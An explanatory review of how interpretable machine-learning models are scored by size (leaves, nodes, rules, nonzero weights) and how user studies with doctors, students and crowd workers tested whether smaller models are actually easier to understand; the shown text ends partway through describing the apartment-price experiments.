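# Measuring explanations of AI models by size, and testing them with real users

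## How explanations are scored, and why size became the usual score

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs, such as a loan application into "approve" or "refuse", or a hospital scan into a diagnosis. People who have to act on these outputs often want to know how the model produced them. But many models are black boxes, meaning that their inner workings are hidden from the person using them, either because the arithmetic is too long for anyone to follow or because a company keeps it secret.

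An explanation is anything shown to a person to make a model's output understandable. It may be a chart of the inputs that mattered most, a sentence in plain English, or the model itself, if it is simple enough to read. The field that builds explanations is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, and many of its researchers use the two names interchangeably.

Researchers have produced hundreds of explanation methods, so they need a way to tell which explanations are better. They can give explanations to readers and observe what the readers can do with them, or they can compute a number. For models meant to be read directly, that number is usually a size measure, which is a count taken from the model or explanation alone, with smaller assumed to be better. A size measure is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for whether a person will understand.

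### What researchers count

Suppose the bank's model is a decision tree, a branching series of questions. The first question is whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. If not, the output is "approve". If so, the second question is whether the applicant earns more than 30,000 a year. The output is "approve" if they do and "refuse" if they don't. The three endpoints are the tree's leaves. Some researchers count leaves. Others count all the nodes, meaning both questions and leaves, or measure the depth, which is the longest run of questions from top to bottom. This tree has five nodes and a depth of two.

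A rule list is a column of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, print a real one, which their algorithm found in data on criminal defendants. It predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
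2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

This list has three rules by their count, which leaves out the default at the end. Counting conditions instead would give five.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the bank holds forty facts about each applicant, the model can have forty weights. In a sparse linear model, most of the weights are exactly zero, so most of the inputs have no effect. A standard fitting method called the lasso produces such models. If three weights are nonzero, the loan officer has three terms to check, and the model's size is three.

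The different counts do not always rank trees in the same order. If every question has two answers, counting leaves and counting nodes give the same ranking, because a tree with H leaves always has H − 1 questions. Depth can give a different ranking, since a tree with eight leaves may be as few as three questions deep or as many as seven. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) count 429 possible shapes for a tree with eight leaves, only one of which is perfectly balanced. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from its root to a leaf. A reader may therefore be able to follow any single prediction through a handful of questions even when the whole tree is too large to take in. Whether such a tree counts as readable depends on whether the reader needs to understand the whole tree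 or only one prediction.

Researchers use size measures for much more than these three kinds of model. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations and found about forty papers that measured size. Some counted the features in an explanation of a single prediction, some measured the average path length in a tree, and some counted the rules in a set. For explanations such as "your loan would have gone through if your income were higher", researchers counted how many things would have to change. People who study the insides of neural networks count the connections in a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour.

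In that review, researchers measured size less often than they checked whether an explanation matched what people already knew about the subject or reproduced the model's outputs. Size is the usual score mainly where the model is its own explanation, as with trees, rules and sparse linear models, because there is no need to check whether the explanation matches the model.

### Error plus a price on size

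Researchers do more than report size after the fact. They build it into training. An algorithm that fits a decision tree needs a single number to minimise, and Hu and colleagues use this one:

total = error + λ × number of leaves

The error is the fraction of training examples that the tree labels wrongly. The constant λ (lambda), which the researcher picks in advance, is the penalty for each leaf. Angelino and colleagues use the same formula with rules in place of leaves, and explain that at λ = 0.01, adding one rule is penalized as much as misclassifying another 1% of the data.

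Take two trees for the bank's problem. Tree A is wrong on 12% of past applications and has 5 leaves. Tree B is wrong on 10% and has 9 leaves.

| λ | Tree A | Tree B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.170 | 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.190 | A |
| 0.004 | 0.12 + 0.020 = 0.140 | 0.10 + 0.036 = 0.136 | B |

The two trees tie at λ = 0.005, where the penalty for B's four extra leaves equals the two percentage points of error they remove. The algorithm returns A above that value and B below it. No loan officer has looked at either tree, so calling A "more interpretable" on the basis of this calculation means only that it has five leaves instead of nine.

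The choice of λ also limits what the best model can look like. Angelino and colleagues derive a maximum length for the best rule list. A list with no rules, which gives everyone the more common answer, is wrong at most half the time, so its total is at most 0.5. A list of K rules has a penalty of λK even if it makes no mistakes, so it cannot be the best list if λK exceeds 0.5. At λ = 0.01, the best list can therefore have at most 50 rules. Angelino and colleagues also show that every rule in the best list must apply to at least a fraction λ of the data. Deleting a rule lowers the penalty by λ and adds at most one error for each case the rule covered, so deleting a rule that covers a smaller fraction than λ always lowers the total. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) warns that if λ is too high, the best rule set can be empty.

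The formula predates the current interest in explanations. *MurTree* (2020), which describes another tree-fitting algorithm, traces it to the 1984 work on classification and regression trees by Breiman and colleagues. Most algorithms that search for the best possible tree control size more crudely, by capping the depth. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) explains that they do this because the capped problem is much easier to solve, even though nobody knows the right depth beforehand.

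Penalizing size also has a justification unrelated to readability. A large tree can fit chance patterns in its training data and then do badly on new cases. A result from statistical learning theory, which Hu and colleagues cite as the Occam's razor bound, guarantees a low upper limit on the expected error on new data when a tree is small and has low training error. This justifies the penalty for prediction, but not its additional use as a stand-in for readability.

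The choice of λ shows the same split. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to set this constant. A researcher can use cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on data held back from training, or can set it to give the trade-off that the user wants. The second method involves the user, but only to state a preference beforehand.

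Rudin and colleagues, who are among the strongest advocates of small readable models, treat size as only one possible choice for the "interpretability penalty" in their objective, which is error plus a constant times that penalty. Another choice is a requirement that risk never falls as some input rises. They say sparsity is usually part of what interpretability means for tables of data but generally not for photographs, since a classifier that looked at only a few pixels would be sparse and still make no sense to anyone. They add that people who build models would not generally equate interpretability with sparsity, and that solving for this objective will not necessarily produce a model interpretable enough to use.

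### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the standard account of how to evaluate an explanation. It distinguishes three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on their real task. If the model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether the diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding comparison with how well explanations written by people help other people do the same task.

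Human-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with people on a simplified task. The participants can be members of the public, who cost less than specialists and are easier to find. One task that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose is forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, the person also sees the output and names a change to the input that would alter it. In a third, the person only picks the better of two explanations.

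Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores the explanation by a formal measure, and the number of leaves is one such measure.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted this last level but considered it most appropriate once someone has validated the class of models or the penalty with people, for instance in a human-grounded experiment. They allowed that it might also suit a method too immature to test with people, or a case where experiments on people would be unethical. A report that a new method gives sparser models than its rivals is evidence about understanding only if earlier experiments have shown that sparsity helps. For trees A and B, those experiments would have to show that people do better with five leaves than with nine on a task resembling the bank's. To justify λ = 0.01, they would also have to show that the improvement is large enough to make up for two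 points of accuracy.

They also asked that the type of evaluation match the claim, which protects much of the work on small models from unfair criticism. Hu and colleagues claim that their algorithm can find the best tree for a given λ and prove that it is the best. A count of leaves and errors is the right evidence for that claim, and a user study would add nothing. But a claim that the tree will help loan officers has to be tested with loan officers.

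Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, which are typical examples the model uses for comparison. Five prototypes can hold far more information than five features. They also suspected that experts might prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one, partly because experts group information into larger cognitive chunks, the units that a reader handles as one item.

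### Why size is attractive

Size became the usual score largely because measuring it takes little time or money. A computer can count a decision tree's leaves almost instantly. A study with people requires recruiting and paying participants and, at most universities, getting approval from an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that this may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage. Studies on crowd-work websites cost less, but critics object that these sites pay badly and operate with little regulation.

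Size can also be measured during training, when people could not judge every candidate model. Hu and colleagues calculate that 20 yes-or-no features allow about 940 million different decision trees of depth three or less. An algorithm can work through or discard all of them using their sizes, but nobody could show them all to people. Nauta and colleagues report from the literature that even after training, small changes in an explanation method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than user studies could test.

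Size also gives researchers a score they can compare and compete on. Two teams that count the leaves of the same decision tree will get the same answer. Nauta and colleagues quote the complaint that results from user studies, by contrast, are "rarely replicable or even comparable".

Some researchers go further and distrust readers as judges. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) observed that most methods optimise model complexity, and that one of the best-known papers in the field openly treats complexity as a proxy for interpretability. Herman's worry, however, was that people trust and understand explanations that match what they already expect. If researchers select the explanations people like best, they may end up with ones that are persuasive but less faithful, meaning that they match what the model really computes less well. This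 is a serious objection to asking people for their opinion. It has less force against a test such as forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output and their answers are checked against it.

The objection also favours size less clearly than it might seem to, because Herman classed cutting an explanation down as itself a persuasive treatment. In the example, a researcher trims a tree from depth 40 to depth 10 because nobody could follow the full version. The trimmed tree is easier to read but describes the model less exactly, and a size measure captures only the gain in readability.

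Beyond the practical reasons for scoring explanations by size, a more basic reason is that size looks like the right measure. Nauta and colleagues call the property "compactness" and argue that an explanation should not overwhelm people, who can hold only a few things in mind at once. Lipton gives the idea a more exact form. In the strictest sense, a person understands a model if they can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. People may disagree about how much time is reasonable, but Lipton argues that human capacity is limited enough that the disagreement can only span a few orders of magnitude.

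Any account of readability has to include size, because nobody can follow a decision tree with 5,000 nodes as easily as one with five. The larger tree has about 2,500 leaves. Even if it is well balanced, so that a bank can give each applicant an answer after a dozen questions, no reader will learn the bank's policy from it. Lipton concluded that no family of models is inherently readable, and that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

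Small models also have practical merits that don't depend on a theory of how people read. On data from Broward County, Florida, Angelino and colleagues found rule lists that were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rudin and colleagues point out that COMPAS may need more than 130 variables, and typing errors in those variables have affected people's scores. A list that needs only age, sex and number of prior offences leaves fewer places for such errors, and a defendant's lawyer can check it by hand.

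Papers typically compare methods whose explanations differ only slightly in size, such as five leaves against nine, or twelve features against eight. Five nodes are clearly easier to follow than 5,000, but that is very little evidence about these smaller differences, where the limits of memory may or may not matter. How the tree is drawn, how familiar the features are and what the reader has to do could each matter more than four extra leaves, and counting leaves doesn't measure any of them.

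### Current practice, and how often anyone asks a reader

Size measures are still commonly used. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, in what they describe as the most extensive study of its kind. For linear models, they measured interpretability by the number of nonzero coefficients (weights), treating anything smaller than a millionth as zero. For trees, they counted all the nodes. They limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six, which allows at most 127 nodes, reasoning that deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes and be hard to interpret.

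They explained that understanding depends on subjective human evaluation, about which there is no consensus and which is nearly impossible to standardise across different kinds of model. They needed a consistent measure for more than 14,000 model evaluations. They also compared models only within a family, trees with trees and linear models with linear models, so they didn't have to decide how many nodes equal one coefficient.

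Within those limits, the counts were useful. They showed that a method that searches for optimal sparse trees produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method, though the trees were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times longer to train. Billa and colleagues call the smaller trees "more easily interpretable". They describe the counts as bounds on the cognitive effort of understanding a model, though the study did not measure any reader's effort. Polynomial regression, which adds squares and products of the inputs, gave models with more terms than plain linear regression. Billa and colleagues judged these models harder to read partly because of the extra terms and partly because a product of two inputs is harder to grasp than either input alone. A count of coefficients misses the second reason, since it counts a product the same as a single input.

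None of this would matter much if Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition were widely met, because researchers could rely on earlier experiments. However, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found some form of human study in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. The team worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and read the 253 papers containing terms that suggested testing with people. Of these, 16 were off topic and 109 had no human study.

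That percentage is best read as a minimum. The search covered just titles and abstracts, so it missed any paper that describes its experiment only in the body. It also required a word such as "human" or "user" right before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched. The 18,254 papers must also include some that didn't need a test. Suh and colleagues mention scientific work in which an explanation reveals a principle that specialists can check directly, though they think such cases are a small minority. They point out that even if their search was off by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%.

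Nauta and colleagues found a much higher figure in a smaller, closer search. They read the main text of 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a model, drawn from twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and the share stayed roughly level over the years. A third offered only examples that looked convincing. The two results are compatible because the earlier figure counts what abstracts mention across a whole literature, while Nauta and colleagues read papers that proposed new methods and had to satisfy reviewers. Their figure is the better estimate for new methods at leading conferences.

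In both reviews, some researchers also skipped evaluation because they considered their models interpretable by design. Suh and colleagues found that some also suggested, often implicitly, that an explanation was obviously clear because it was short. When researchers did run user studies, the participants were seldom the people the explanation was meant for. In Nauta and colleagues' sample of 312 papers, only 23% of the user studies (about 16 papers) involved experts in the relevant field.

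## Early tests of decision trees and rules with doctors, students and other readers

In one of the earliest tests, reported in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) showed two neurologists a set of machine-learned rules for dementia screening and asked how willing they would be to follow them. The team expected the doctors to prefer rules that agreed with medical knowledge, and that agreement is not measured by the size of the rules.

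### Dementia rules that neurologists would not follow

Doctors screen for early dementia with short tests. The patient gives the date, says the months backwards, repeats a name and address, and tries to recall them a few minutes later. The doctor adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold. Pazzani and colleagues had these scores for about 300 patients, along with each patient's age, sex and years of education, and used an algorithm called FOCL to look for something more accurate than the total. FOCL produced this rule list:

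1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, the patient is normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to recite the address correctly and is over 86, the patient is normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, the patient is normal.
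4. Otherwise, the patient is impaired.

This list has three rules and seven conditions, so it would do well on any size measure. But under its first rule, not knowing the date counts as evidence that a patient is healthy.

A monotonicity constraint prevents this. For each input, an expert declares whether higher values make impairment more or less likely. More errors, for example, can only make it more likely. FOCL builds a rule by adding one condition at a time, and it skips any condition that contradicts a declared direction. In a rule for normal patients, it can set a maximum number of mistakes in recalling the address, but not a minimum. Pazzani and colleagues also declared that the risk of impairment rises with age and falls with education. Four of the seven conditions above violate these constraints: not knowing the date, not knowing the street, needing extra repetitions and being over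 86.

FOCL picks up such conditions partly by chance. Each condition it adds leaves fewer patients to learn from, and in a small group an uninformative answer can look informative. Several conditions also often separate the patients about equally well, and FOCL picks one regardless of whether it makes sense.

Shortening the lists removed most of the violations. When FOCL simply ordered its rules by accuracy, an average list had 18.63 conditions, of which 12.13 were violations. When it also trimmed the rules, the average fell to 4.65 conditions, but nearly half of these (2.13) were still violations. The constraints removed those too without reducing accuracy. The lists were right on 90.7% of new patients with the constraints and 90.6% without them. Pazzani and colleagues then reversed every constraint, so that FOCL had to treat errors as signs of health. Accuracy fell only to 88.1%, which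 was still higher than the 86.7% that a standard tree-building algorithm achieved on the same data, so nobody could have told from accuracy alone that the rules were backwards.

For the survey, the team generated 16 lists with the constraints and 16 without, printed each on its own sheet, and shuffled the sheets. Each neurologist rated every list from 0 to 10 on how willing they would be to follow it in screening.

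| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, lists without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating, lists with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and violations | 0.433 | 0.623 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.208 | 0.020 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of rules | 0.278 | 0.011 |

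The constraints raised both neurologists' average ratings by a little over two points. Neurologist 1's ratings are weak evidence on their own, because that doctor had worked with the project for about a year and knew its aim. But Neurologist 2 had no connection with the project and did not know its purpose. For Neurologist 2, list length had almost no relationship with the rating.

The lists were all short, however, and the two groups differed by less than 10% in average size. The ratings show that violations matter more than length among lists of about four or five conditions, which is close to the range in which many papers compare methods by size. They don't show whether a neurologist would accept a much longer list, such as one with forty conditions.

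Neurologist 2 still found the rules unacceptable when they were constrained to agree with medical knowledge, giving those lists an average of only 2.38 out of 10. One possible reason is that one of the lists calls any patient with more than 17 years of education normal, whatever the patient's answers. That rule satisfies every constraint, since more education always counts in the patient's favour, but it would classify a retired professor with obvious memory loss as normal.

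### Students using tables, trees and rules

The neurologists judged the rules without having to use them. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested how well people could use decision tables, trees and rules. They recruited business students with no experience of any of these formats and gave them three kinds of problem: classify a case with the model, check whether the model agrees with a statement, and decide whether two models are equivalent. They recorded whether the answers were right, how long the students took and how confident they were.

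They compared four formats. Two were binary decision trees and ordinary if-then rules. The third was oblique rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in a weighted sum, such as "if income minus twice the debt exceeds 10,000". The fourth was decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid so that every case matches exactly one entry. The bank's five-node tree from the previous section looks like this as a decision table:

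| Missed a payment in the past year? | Earns more than 30,000? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | No | Refuse |

Students did significantly better with decision tables on accuracy, speed and confidence, and most voted them the easiest to use. Counting rules or nodes cannot predict this result, because the same lending policy can be written as a table, a tree or a set of rules, and there is no agreed way to convert node counts into counts of table entries.

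Students also answered less accurately, took longer and felt less sure with larger models, which supported the usual assumption about size. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that smaller models tend to be easier to interpret and that a model loses its practical value beyond some level of complexity. These results are better evidence for size measures than any rating, because the experiment measured whether students answered correctly.

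However, the link between size and performance was weaker in parts of the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, also point out that the study did not report whether the students knew anything about the subjects of the models. If they knew nothing, each extra condition was one more arbitrary item to keep track of, which might not be true for a specialist.

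### When readers preferred the larger model

Allahyari and Lavesson examined prior knowledge in the same year. They showed students pairs of models, generated by three tree-building and three rule-learning algorithms, and asked which was more understandable. One dataset concerned labour agreements, which the students could be expected to know something about, and the other concerned the choice of contact lenses, which they were not expected to know. The students judged larger models more understandable for labour agreements and smaller ones more understandable for contact lenses.

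Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that people who know a subject can follow a large model, and that the extra steps and attributes may even help them see how it reaches a decision. This is reasonable, but two datasets are not enough to establish it, because labour agreements and contact lenses differ in many ways besides familiarity.

Later researchers have cited this study for opposite findings. Fürnkranz and colleagues list it as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, while Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, cite it for a negative correlation between complexity and understandability. Each description matches the results on one of the study's two datasets. Fürnkranz and colleagues also put the number of students at 100, while Piltaver and colleagues put it at 50.

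Even earlier, in a 1993 study by Kononenko that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision-tree algorithm because they were too short. The experts preferred a display from a naive Bayes classifier, a model that gives every attribute its own weight. The display included more of the patient's attributes than the rules did, and sorted them into those that supported the diagnosis and those that counted against it.

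In 2014, Freitas reviewed five kinds of readable model and argued against using size as the only criterion. Size reflects a model's form but not its meaning, so the dementia list above gets the same score as a sensible list with seven conditions. Minimising size can also produce a model too simple for experts to take seriously. In the extreme case, the model has no conditions and gives everyone the most common answer. Anyone can apply it, but few people would accept it as a way to diagnose dementia or grant loans.

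Freitas objected to size as the sole criterion, so it can still play a role. A researcher could meet much of his objection by searching for a small model among those that satisfy monotonicity constraints, as Pazzani and colleagues did. A training objective that adds a penalty for each leaf to the error does not enforce such constraints by itself.

### Which parts of a tree slow people down

Piltaver and colleagues ran the most detailed of these early studies. They built decision trees that sort animals into mammals, birds, fish and four other classes, using attributes such as whether the animal has feathers or lays eggs. They chose animals because everyone would know the subject. They varied the number of leaves (from 3 to 11), the number of branches at each question, and how far down the tree a reader had to go for the answer, which they called question depth. Question depth depends on the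 problem as well as the tree, since even a large tree has some leaves near the top.

The 69 respondents were data-mining researchers at a Slovenian institute and staff and students of informatics at a Croatian university. All of them did the classification problems, and 52 completed the whole survey of 98 questions. To stop practice from favouring the later questions, the team varied the order from person to person. In the first four tasks, answers could be right or wrong:

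| Task | What the reader did | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Used the tree to find an animal's class | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | Said which attributes would have to change to put the animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement about animals | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover | Found the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that cannot fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

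Question depth had the strongest and most consistent effect. In the classification task, the team made 18 comparisons that increased question depth but kept the number of leaves and branches the same. Readers took significantly longer in 13 of them and rated the question as significantly harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed readers and made questions seem harder, but only when the answer was not close to the top of the tree.

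The number of leaves mattered more in the discovery task, where readers had to look over the whole tree instead of following one path. This fits Lipton's distinction between the two. A bank choosing a tree for loan officers, who process one applicant at a time, might therefore care most about the length of the common paths, while an auditor looking for odd policies would care about the number of leaves.

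Neither property had much effect on whether people got the answer right. Accuracy tended to fall as question depth increased in every task except classification, but the drop was not statistically significant. Almost everyone got the classification task right, which left little room for a difference. The readers' background made a clearer difference. In the discovery task, people with doctorates in data mining were right 89% of the time and students 64%. Readers were also slower and less accurate when checking a negated statement than a positive one, and this effect was larger than that of question depth, leaves or branches.

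Piltaver and colleagues then asked respondents to rate the comprehensibility of 11 trees, and calculated how closely the average ratings correlated with various measures of the trees. The correlation was highest for the number of leaves, at 0.97. It was 0.88 for the total number of nodes, 0.57 for tree depth and 0.17 for the number of branches at each question. When respondents compared a tree with 4 leaves and one with 10, over 90% found the smaller one more comprehensible.

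A correlation of 0.97 is about as high as a size measure could get, and it supports counting leaves to compare small trees on one subject. However, it is a correlation between averages, which is usually higher than one between individual answers, and it is based on 11 trees, none of which the respondents found difficult on average. Presentation could matter as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average preference was 1.92 for 4 leaves over 10, 2.31 for a drawn tree over the same tree in plain text, and 1.54 for meaningful attribute names over meaningless ones.

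Because question depth had slowed people most, the team also proposed measures that include it. One adds up the depths of all the leaves, and a researcher can weight each leaf by its importance. The bank's tree has leaves at depths 1, 2 and 2, so its total is 5. If 80% of applicants reach the first leaf and 10% reach each of the others, weighting by those shares gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, the average number of questions per applicant. The other measure replaces depth with the number of branches a reader passes on the way to each leaf. Without weights, the two measures had correlations of 0.74 and 0.90 with the ratings. Weighting the branch measure by the share of cases at each leaf raised its correlation to 0.94, still slightly below that of the plain count of leaves.

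The number of leaves best matched people's opinions of a tree, but a different property most affected their performance. This makes sense, because a person rating a tree looks at all of it, while a person classifying an animal reads one path. A researcher who relied on ratings to choose a measure would pick the number of leaves, and might overlook the property that accounts for most of a user's time.

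### Usable models and plausible models

Fürnkranz and colleagues argued that these studies conflict partly because they measured different things under the same name. Under the definitions they proposed, one model is more comprehensible than another for a given task if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. It is more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it.

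A model can be easy to use without being acceptable. Their example is a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply correctly but not believable. The dementia list is a less obvious example.

The researchers knew of no earlier study that had directly tested how a rule's plausibility relates to its size, so they ran one. They generated pairs of rules, one shorter and one longer, that applied to similar numbers of cases and were mostly about equally accurate. Under the short rule in one pair, a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, while under the long rule it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada chose the more plausible rule and rated how strongly they preferred it. The researchers picked subjects that the workers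 would understand but could not check from their own knowledge.

The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments of 158 pairs of rules. The measure was Kendall's τ, a correlation from −1 to 1. A positive value here means that people tended to favour the longer rule.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
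| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Of the four values, only those for cities and mushrooms were statistically significant. People did not significantly prefer the shorter rule in any of the four cases. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs, so a few persuasive long rules could account for much of it.

Some workers may have preferred long rules because they misread them. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, who had been active in social causes as a student. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. One proposed explanation is that people read "and" as adding groups together, as in "he invited friends and colleagues". To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the rule experiment for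 cities and mushrooms, adding screening questions that people could pass only if they understood that all the conditions had to hold. For cities, the preference for longer rules disappeared, with τ falling from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms, τ fell from 0.37 to 0.28 and remained significant.

Misreading "and" may explain part of the preference. But the screening also raised the share of workers who failed the opening quiz, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who remained were probably more careful in general. Unlike the answer about Linda, preferring a longer rule is not a logical error, because extra conditions in the "if" part of a rule narrow the cases it applies to and can make it more reliable for those cases.

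Plausibility is a poor guide to how well the data support a rule. In another experiment, workers judging rules about films saw how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. They favoured rules with a higher success rate but ignored the number of films, although a rate based on 995 films is much more reliable than one based on 55.

### How far the distinction resolves the conflict

Much of the disagreement follows the distinction that Fürnkranz and colleagues drew. When Huysmans and colleagues had students apply models, larger ones led to more mistakes. When Pazzani and colleagues asked doctors whether they would follow a rule, length hardly mattered, and Kononenko's doctors wanted more detail. The ratings that Piltaver and colleagues collected can be made to fit too. Although they were opinions and favoured small trees, the rating scale was about use. One of its answers described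 a tree that the reader could apply after a single reading, remember easily and explain to someone else without looking at it.

The difference between using a model and accepting it cannot explain the results of Allahyari and Lavesson, who asked the same question about both datasets and got opposite answers. Familiarity with the subject is not enough to explain them either, because the people who rated the animal trees knew the subject and still preferred fewer leaves. One possible explanation, which none of these researchers tested, is that a reader who already knows that a trout is a fish gains nothing from further questions, while a verdict on a labour agreement is more convincing when it is based on more of the terms.

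The results for trees also fit poorly with the definition of comprehensibility used by Fürnkranz and colleagues, which is based on mistakes. They say that Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relationship between complexity and interpretability, but complexity was mainly related to how long readers took and their opinions of the trees. Judged by mistakes alone, trees with more leaves were about as comprehensible as those with fewer. The extra seconds would matter more to someone processing hundreds of loan applications a day than to a doctor with one difficult patient.

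The studies also differed in their readers. In *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019) note that Huysmans and colleagues, Allahyari and Lavesson, and Piltaver and colleagues all enrolled students. Bibal and colleagues defend this in some cases, because students who have taken the same courses differ less from one another, which makes the effect of the model easier to see. But across the studies, doctors only judged models, while the people who had to apply them were mostly students and computer scientists. The doctors' lack of interest in brevity could therefore come from their expertise, as Doshi-Velez and Kim's suspicion about experts would suggest, and not from being asked to judge models rather than apply them. The crowd workers are some evidence against that explanation. They had no special knowledge of mushrooms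 or traffic accidents, and they also showed no preference for the shorter rule when asked which was more plausible.

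## The apartment-price experiments: a smaller model was easier to predict but did not improve decisions

In the early studies of trees and rules, people answered questions about a model or gave their opinion of it. They did not use the model to help them make a decision of their own, as a loan officer does. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see how it worked. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

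### Two models with the same predictions

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York City. Participants saw eight facts about each one: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The smaller model used only the bathrooms and the floor area:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

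For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000.

The larger model used all eight features. To keep it close to the smaller one, the researchers reused the three numbers above and fitted only the other six coefficients. The two models were almost equally accurate overall. For the same apartment, the larger model predicted $957,560. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, so they saw $1.0 million with either model. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the rounded predictions matched.

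The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box that gave only the prediction.

Comparisons of large and small models usually mix up how easy a model is to follow with how often it is right. Loan officers might do better with a five-leaf tree than with a nine-leaf tree only because the smaller tree was right more often on the cases they happened to see. In the apartment experiments, everyone saw the same ordinary apartments with the same predictions, so any difference between the groups beyond chance had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

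A drawback of this control was that people with the two-feature model could see six facts that it did not use, and may have thought it crude. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after a story about a model that predicts well how often people go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that someone has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person.

### Predicting a model, following it and catching its mistakes

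For each test apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. If m is the model's prediction, u_m the participant's guess at it, and u_a the participant's own estimate, the three outcomes are:

- **Simulation error**, |m − u_m|, which shows how well a person can predict the model. This is a forward-simulation test.
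- **Deviation**, |m − u_a|, which shows how closely a person follows the model.
- **Correction of large mistakes**, which is the same deviation, measured on unusual apartments that the model prices far too high.

Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million, the model predicts $1.0 million, and the participant then estimates the price at $900,000. The participant's simulation error is $200,000, and their deviation is $100,000.

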